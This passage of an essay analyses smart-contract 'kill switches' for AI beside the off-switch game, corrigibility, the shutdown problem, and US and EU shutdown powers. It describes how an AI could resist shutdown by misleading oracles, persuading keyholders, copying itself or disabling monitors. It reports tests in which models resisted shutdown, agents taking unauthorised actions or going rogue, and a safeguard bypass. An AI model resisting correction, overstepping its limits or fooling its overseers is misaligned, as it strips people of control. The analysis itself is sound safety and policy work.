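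An AI has less reason to object to a pause that people review within hours. Suppose people soon let good actions go ahead, so that a wrongful pause reduces the payoff by 1 instead of 10, and permanently stop the bad actions that the contract catches. The robot would then prefer deferring to the contract if it caught more than 15 per cent of bad actions, even if it also paused every good one. An automatic trigger can still stop a machine whose AI objects, but its designers shouldn't count on the AI's cooperation.

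### Supervisors whose signals mislead

The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) found in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small chance of error can matter even with a human supervisor. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth slightly more, 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since the hotel is worth 45 on average if she wants it.

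Alice's answer may mislead Rob, though, either because he mishears it or because she is lying, perhaps to herself. If that happens with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Rob then books the hotel without asking.

Neth distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and still make its own choice, hearing it would do no harm. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would listen to Alice and book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring takes that choice away, and so does a shutdown contract, because its order is supposed to take effect automatically. An AI might therefore be willing to treat the contract's state as evidence without letting that state determine whether it shuts down.

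Neth argues that whether Rob is right to ignore an unreliable answer depends on whether Rob began with reasonable beliefs about what people want. Specifying those beliefs is presumably as hard as specifying the right goals, which the game was meant to let designers avoid.

He also doubts that every AI will want to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may reasonably avoid evidence that could mislead it, and revising beliefs perfectly takes too much computation for realistic problems.

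Two other papers relax the game's assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the AI information that the human lacks. Under the best strategy, the AI then sometimes avoids shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. A contract is likely to have less information than a human supervisor, because it receives only what its oracle reports.

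### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, started from what people would want of an AI whose goals might be wrong. They call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they set four conditions. A contract could help a little with three of them:

| A corrigible AI | What a contract could add |
|---|---|
| Tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off | Nothing |
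| Does not manipulate or deceive its programmers | A signature threshold, so that fooling one person isn't enough |
| Repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them | A record that survives without the AI's help, though meters and cables may still break |
| Preserves people's ability to correct it and any systems it creates | An order that the AI can't delete, though a new system may be beyond the enforcer's reach |

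Researchers have tried to design a reward that would make an AI obey a shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the AI has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the AI has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something dangerous.

Setting the two sides equal, a method called *utility indifference*, creates new problems. The AI behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't accept any inconvenience to make sure that the machines it builds also obey. It may also press the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But if the AI builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it values that plan at 10, because it considers only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin lands heads.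 The AI could use a contract's automatic trigger in the same way, by making sure that bad news trips it.

### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) narrows the question to designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He notes that people could always stop an agent if they controlled the button, the button always worked, and the agent always responded to it.

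A smart contract can help keep the shutdown button working, because the AI can't delete or rewrite the contract. It helps with human control only if people hold keys to it. If the only trigger is a computing limit, nobody can order a shutdown while the AI's total computing use is below that limit. The contract also doesn't make the AI respond to the button or make the AI competent.

Thornley proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, most of them ordinary requirements of consistency:

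1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
2. An agent that is discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent looks for facts and always wants more of them. It may have a short run or a long one, and finds between 0 and 5 facts in either. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent about at most six.
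3. A patient agent will pay to influence the button. If it would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it may give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would cost it tomorrow's 101.

Thornley's preferred solution is to drop the condition that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one has no motive to change the length. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins well in whatever time they had, but left the length of the game to chance. Thorstad objects that they tend to collect fewer coins than ordinary agents, which are more likely to extend the game when doing so would yield more coins. He adds that this loss can be arbitrarily large. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,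 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for agents that leave some outcomes unranked. If such training worked outside grid worlds, it would provide something a contract lacks, an agent with no reason to interfere with any of the five links.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. If such an AI gained a dangerous ability, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would alert its developers. The standard objection is that the AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this.

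### How likely resistance is

Thorstad thinks the case for expecting resistance in a real emergency is weak. An agent may prefer to keep running and still stop when asked, just as his dog drops something disgusting on command. A human's urgent request is also evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares at all about people would take it into account. He argues that anyone who still expects resistance has to assume the agent is badly confused about human wishes or largely indifferent to them.

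His argument applies better to an order from people than to one from a meter. It also assumes some of the good will that a shutdown switch is supposed to work without. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises another formal argument, that agents tend to avoid shutdown under most possible goals. The paper argues that what holds for most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

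Thorstad also reviews recent tests in which some leading models resisted shutdown. One often did so even after being instructed to allow it, although clearer instructions removed the resistance in a follow-up on three models. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a toy simulation in which a trained agent could disable its overseer. The agent did better by doing so when its reward for care fell below about 0.82 times its own reward. Results like these show that resistance is possible, but not how often it would occur in an emergency.

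### The links an AI could influence most easily

An AI that wanted to resist shutdown would probably leave the contract alone, because it could resist without changing the contract's code. Thornley lists ways a powerful agent might keep people from pressing a shutdown button: hiding what it does, arguing misleadingly, making promises or threats, recruiting other agents, creating a decoy button, or making versions of itself that ignore the real one.

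The oracle and the keyholders look like the easiest targets when the trigger is a judgement about the AI's behaviour, because much of their evidence comes from the AI. The AI can influence them through its ordinary work, without breaking into anything. The operator may be nearly as easy to persuade, since a company that earns money from the AI already has a reason to believe it is safe.

An AI would need technical access to interfere with the path from the blockchain to the machine, and doing so is more likely to attract attention than altering evidence or persuading keyholders. Requiring permits to run also makes this interference less useful, because a broken connection eventually stops the AI. A chip that won't run without a permit is harder for the AI to get around than an operator, but the people who sign the permits are no harder to persuade than an operator is. Designers therefore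 gain most by using evidence that the AI can't edit, such as a separate meter's reading of the building's power, and by choosing keyholders who don't depend on the AI for advice.

An AI could also try to use the switch against other AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes, among its research questions about off-switches, how to prevent a misaligned AI from shutting off other AI activities. If the AI shut off its own monitor, the smart contract would lose the oracle that reports on the AI's behavior.

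### When nobody trusts the AI's motives

An ordinary off button is enough for an AI that people trust to defer to them. The best argument for a shutdown contract is that people need a switch outside the AI's reach when they don't trust it. Thornley's example of an AI that is easy to stop is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero presumably doesn't know that anyone could shut it down, and it couldn't prevent a shutdown, so its preferences don't affect whether people can stop it.

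Making the contract more accurate doesn't help with an AI that has bad motives. If the AI in the earlier game gains 10 from acting whether or not people benefit, deferring is worth only 6 to it even when the contract makes no errors (e = 0). It therefore has a reason to resist, and only a mechanism it can't bypass will stop it.

The value of a contract-based switch depends on how likely the AI is to resist. In an invented example, a resisting AI would defeat an ordinary switch 80 per cent of the time and a contract-based one 60 per cent of the time. The contract would then prevent one failed shutdown in every 500 emergencies if the AI had a 1 per cent chance of resisting, and one in every ten emergencies if the chance were 50 per cent. The gap between the two switches would shrink as AIs became more capable, because the contract protects only one of the five links.

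A switch that is hard to bypass can also give the AI more reason to leave it alone. In the contract version of the game, suppose bypassing the switch reduces the robot's payoff by c. The robot then defers until e reaches 0.4 + c/10, so a penalty of 1 raises the limit from 0.4 to 0.5. If the stakes are ten times larger, the same penalty raises it only to 0.41. The penalty that matters is the one for the easiest bypass, so a stronger contract makes no difference if the AI can more easily persuade the operator.

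Soares and colleagues would rather not rely on restraining an AI at all. They consider it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an AI smarter than its makers may find a way round limits that looked solid to them. They compare this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. Their advice is good for whoever designs the AI, but it doesn't help a government or a customer deal with an AI that somebody else built without following it.

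## Shutdown by developers and governments, compared with a contract

AI companies and their customers already stop AI systems without a blockchain, and governments have begun to intervene too. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models worldwide the same day. Developers and governments start with an advantage over a shutdown contract, because the developer controls the machines and the government can punish a developer that disobeys.

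### Where an operator can cut an agent off

An AI agent usually consists of two programs on different computers. The model receives a description of the situation and replies with the next action. A smaller agent program carries out the action, using whatever passwords and network connections its owner has given it, then reports the result and asks again. An operator can break this loop in several places, and each cut may leave something running:

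| What the operator cuts | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent program | New actions | Programs the agent has already started elsewhere |
| The link to the model | New decisions | Actions already in the queue |
| The agent's credentials | Access to accounts and services | Work that needs no login |
| The agent's network access | Contact with the outside | Work on the machine itself |
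| The model | Every agent that uses it | Copies of the weights on other people's computers |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published advice on running AI agents. It says every operator should be able to "pull the plug" immediately. The centre warns that this may take more than stopping the agent's process, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and break its connection to the model. The advice appeared in a blog post on 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

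Much of the advice is about preparing for a quick stop. Each agent should have its own identity, so that an operator can revoke its access without locking out the staff. The network should allow only explicitly approved connections. A proxy, a server between the agent and the services it uses, can add credentials to the agent's requests without showing them to the agent. Switching off the proxy then cuts the agent off from everything it reaches that way.

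The NCSC also wants credentials to last for the shortest practical time. The agent then loses its access soon after the operator stops renewing them, so in everyday use the credentials act as a permit to run. Earlier NCSC guidance, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, also favours temporary credentials and says that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot contain its actions.

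Operators should make their logs immutable where they can, so that investigators can trust them afterwards. An ordinary append-only log is enough for this. People also choose blockchains for immutability, but here it protects the evidence of what the agent did, not the order to stop it.

In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says that someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". A contract with a 5-of-9 threshold requires something like a meeting, because five of the nine signers have to agree. A company can let one engineer stop its agent because she or a colleague can restart it if stopping it was a mistake.

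An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives one measurement of how fast an operator can act. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. AISI had run the same challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. The agents had already taken these actions by then, so earlier detection would have helped more than a faster way to give the order. The institute also wanted to stop, so its speed is poor evidence of how a company would behave if stopping meant losing its main product.

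### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

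CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It left its other models running.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter over the signature of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. This one relied on two powers:

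- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers both applications novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its export bureau had advised that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. A licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose, was also unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter did not specify which controlled items the models might help produce.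 A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

Few people took part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Accounts of the cause differ mainly over how serious the problem was. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details. The company said in its first statement that the government had described a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, but only verbally. On 30 June, it said the source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Mayer Brown relays a more alarming press account, in which a US company told senior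 officials that the bypass gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks.

Anthropic replies that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it names the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim. Commerce's public statements are much vaguer. In a letter of 26 June quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick mentions work "to address risks associated with the Covered Models" without naming the risks. The public evidence therefore points towards a wrongful trigger, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

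The suspension ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce dropped the requirement for both. A letter seen by Reuters and summarised by DW links the second step to commitments by Anthropic, including one to look for security problems proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

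Anthropic's account doesn't describe a new check on nationality, though the order was about nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) also found it unclear what the company had changed to keep foreign nationals out. An American could have used the same bypass. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted to deal with the bypass quickly and used the law they had, which covers exports and foreigners.

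A shutdown contract requiring five of nine signatures would have stopped one official from acting alone, but it would have done less about the other problems. The dispute was about the reasons for the order, and valid signatures don't show whether the signatories were right. Blockchains are best at recording that an order exists and when it arrived, which nobody disputed. If the contract had suspended only foreign users, Anthropic would still have been unable to identify them.

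### The AI Kill Switch Act and the EU's stop button

Anthropic did not object in principle to a government power to block unsafe models, but it asked for a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Six weeks later Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced a bill that would create a process for emergencies. Days earlier OpenAI had announced that one of its AI agents had gone rogue in a security test and set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, as Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. The bill's printed text is dated 13 July, before that announcement, so the announcement cannot have prompted its drafting.

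The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

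The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
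4. It escapes control by pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights.

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. In smart-contract terms, the Secretary would be both the oracle and the only keyholder, and the company would be the enforcer. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that Homeland Security would get no direct access to a developer's servers.

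Several safeguards limit this power. An order must be proportionate, so the Secretary might only require a company to restrict some accounts. The company must preserve the weights and records so that a mistaken shutdown can be reversed, and it must notify users where it can. Inspectors verify compliance, and Congress gets a report. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force meanwhile, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

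The conditions leave gaps. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agent went rogue during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent left that environment, but a company could argue that it still applied. Anthropic's June suspension would be hard to fit under any of the four headings, because Fable did what its users asked. The bill would not prevent Commerce from using export law again in such a case.

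Another clause excuses a technical defect that leads to a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause may be meant for trivial lapses, but its literal wording also covers a company that discovers during an emergency that its off-switch is broken and repairs it three weeks later.

Fines under the bill would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million for disobeying an emergency order. For a company at the $500 million threshold, the $20 million fine is almost 15 times its daily revenue. A company that takes in $50 billion a year from its models makes about $137 million a day, nearly seven times the maximum fine. For a company of that size, a lawsuit is a more serious threat than the fine, since the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026.

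Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. Once those rules apply, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This gives control of the shutdown to the organisation using the system rather than to a government minister.

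Shutdown by contract must also leave the system in a safe state. If an AI controls traffic signals, cutting its power may be more dangerous than letting it finish the current cycle. A contract can record that the system must stop, but engineers have to design the stopping procedure for each system.

### Speed, refusal, abuse and correction

The table compares an operator's own shutdown and a government order with a shutdown contract that has a keyholder threshold and relies on an ordinary operator to enforce it.

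| Measure | Operator's own decision | Government order | Shutdown contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed after discovery | About an hour at AISI | Same day in June 2026, once officials had decided | About 49 minutes on Ethereum, plus the enforcer's time |
| Who can refuse | The operator | The operator, at the risk of fines and court orders | The enforcer, or enough keyholders who decline to sign |
| Who can abuse it | Staff or intruders with the right credentials | The official who holds the power | Whoever gets enough keys, the upgrade key or control of the oracle |
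| Correcting a wrongful trigger | Restart at once | 18 days in June 2026 | Restart signatures and a delay; impossible if the shutdown is permanent |
| Legal accountability | The company | Courts and Congress | Unclear, unless a law or agreement names the keyholders |
| Cover across borders | Wherever the operator controls access | Companies the government can punish | Anyone can read the order; only willing enforcers obey |
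| Proof of the order | Internal logs | A letter that may stay secret | A public, dated entry |

The contract has less of a speed advantage than its supporters suggest. The 49-minute figure excludes the time an engineer needs to carry out the order, and it is realistic only if the keyholders can judge the evidence within half an hour. An operator that wants to stop the system can cut the connection before the keyholders have finished reading the evidence.

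The June case suggests that a company is less likely to refuse a government's order than one issued through a contract. Anthropic obeyed the government's order the same day, at considerable cost, even though it thought the order was a misunderstanding. A company would have no legal obligation to obey nine strangers with valid signatures unless it had signed an agreement or a law backed the contract. A government could use the contract as its official channel for shutdown orders and make it an offence to ignore the recorded state. The government would then impose the penalty, and the blockchain would only count the signatures.

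The contract compares worst on accountability. The customer who challenged the June directive could sue the United States. If five keyholders in five countries had signed a wrongful order, a customer might have to find out who they were and which court could hear the case. The operator could also be at legal risk, because a company that cuts off its customers usually has a defence if the law requires it to, but may be breaking its promises to them if it is only acting on a smart contract. Careful drafting can fix these problems by naming the keyholders, choosing a court and writing the switch into customers' terms, but the contract then depends on ordinary law as much as shutdown by a developer or government does.

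The contract's greatest advantage is that it provides proof of the order. When Just Security, a legal journal, analysed the June directive, the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis. The Kill Switch Act would require that users be notified of an order where practicable, but it would not require the Secretary to publish it. A signed public entry would let customers read the exact terms and would stop officials from later denying or backdating the order. The Secretary could also do this without a contract, by signing the order and posting it in an ordinary public log.

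### Objections to any off-switch

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use a shutdown power fast enough to stop a real cyberattack, and thinks officials are far more likely to misuse it. A threshold of keyholders outside the government would ease his worry about misuse, since no official could act alone, but it would not address his worry about speed.

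Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the official standard and stop competing to exceed it. A smart contract would probably make this worse, because a company could advertise that nobody can tamper with its off-switch, and customers might not ask whether the connection between the blockchain and the machine is just as secure.

Another objection, that AI runs in too many places for any one switch to reach, holds for models whose weights are openly available, because nobody could recall them. Anthropic offered Fable 5 through its own platform and three other companies' clouds, but it could still withdraw the model everywhere because it controlled access to it. If several independent companies host an AI, a contract helps them a little. They can all read the same order at the same moment and check its signatures, instead of having to judge whether a telephone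 caller really works for Homeland Security. But the hosts have to know that they are running the system, and a contract can't find unreported copies.

Shutting down an AI system does more harm when people depend on it. Allied countries lost some of their ability to defend their computers when the two models became unavailable in June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies must be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

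A contract tends to make this problem worse, because it allows only the exceptions its programmers included. Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations with a letter, but a contract whose only states are RUNNING, PAUSED and SHUT_DOWN could not restore a system just for hospitals. Programmers could add a list of exempt users, but somebody would need a key to change the list, and an operator who obtained that key could exempt itself.

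The switch is also a target for attackers, as Nvidia argued about its chips. A contract removes the easiest attack, which is to bribe or impersonate the one person in charge, but its code is usually public, so attackers can practise on their own copy for months before trying the real one. If one contract covers many AI systems, an attacker who steals its keys could stop them all. Separate contracts with different keyholders would limit the damage but would need many more trustworthy people.

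### Two states that do not trust each other

These points make a contract look unattractive where one government has authority over the operator. The case for a contract is stronger between rival states. In a hypothetical example, states A and B each run AI systems that the other fears, and both want a way to stop them in an emergency. A will not give B a switch for A's systems, because B could use it to cripple A's economy or army. A also does not trust B to stop its own systems, and no court has power over both states.

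They could appoint nine keyholders, three from each state and three from neutral countries, and apply the same threshold to an order against either side:

| Signatures needed | What B needs in order to stop A's systems |
|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | Its own three keyholders and one neutral |
| 5 of 9 | Its own three and two neutrals |
| 6 of 9 | Its own three and all three neutrals |
| 7 of 9 or more | At least one of A's keyholders |

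If seven or more signatures are required, each state can veto the shutdown of its own systems, so the switch can't stop a government that wants to keep them running. If four are required, B needs to win over only one neutral signatory. The practical choice is five or six, depending on how much A and B trust the neutral countries. A contract counts the signatures reliably, but the two governments must first agree on who the signatories will be.

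The blockchain is useful here mainly because neither state has to keep the record. Suppose one of A's keyholders defects to B. A removes her key on Monday, and on Tuesday B produces an order with her signature and claims that she signed it on Sunday. Her signature is genuine whichever day she signed, so it doesn't settle the date. If each state keeps its own log, the logs may disagree about whether the order came before the removal. On a public blockchain, an order that wasn't recorded before her removal doesn't count. A log kept by a trusted neutral body would do the same, but if both states trusted one body that much, they could let it control the switch.

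This advantage depends on a chain that neither state controls. A rich state could buy or seize a third of the stake on Ethereum and delay finality, though everyone would see the delay. A chain that relies on a few companies in one country would be much worse, since that country's government could pressure them.

The more serious difficulty is carrying out the order. If A's soldiers guard the data centre, the contract can order A to stop but can't cut the power. B needs inspectors on the site or chips that require permits. The blockchain record still helps, because A can't claim that it never received a valid order, and B could resume its own work or ask other countries for sanctions. But A could still gain months by cheating if it keeps inspectors out, compared with about a day if they can confirm within a day that the machines have stopped.

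Allies could want such an arrangement too, since a decision in Washington cut some of them off in June from models they relied on. A shutdown contract would not have protected them. It makes an order to stop hard to suppress, but the allies needed assurance that the models would stay on. Even if the contract's state had been "may run" throughout June, Anthropic would still have had to obey the Commerce Department.
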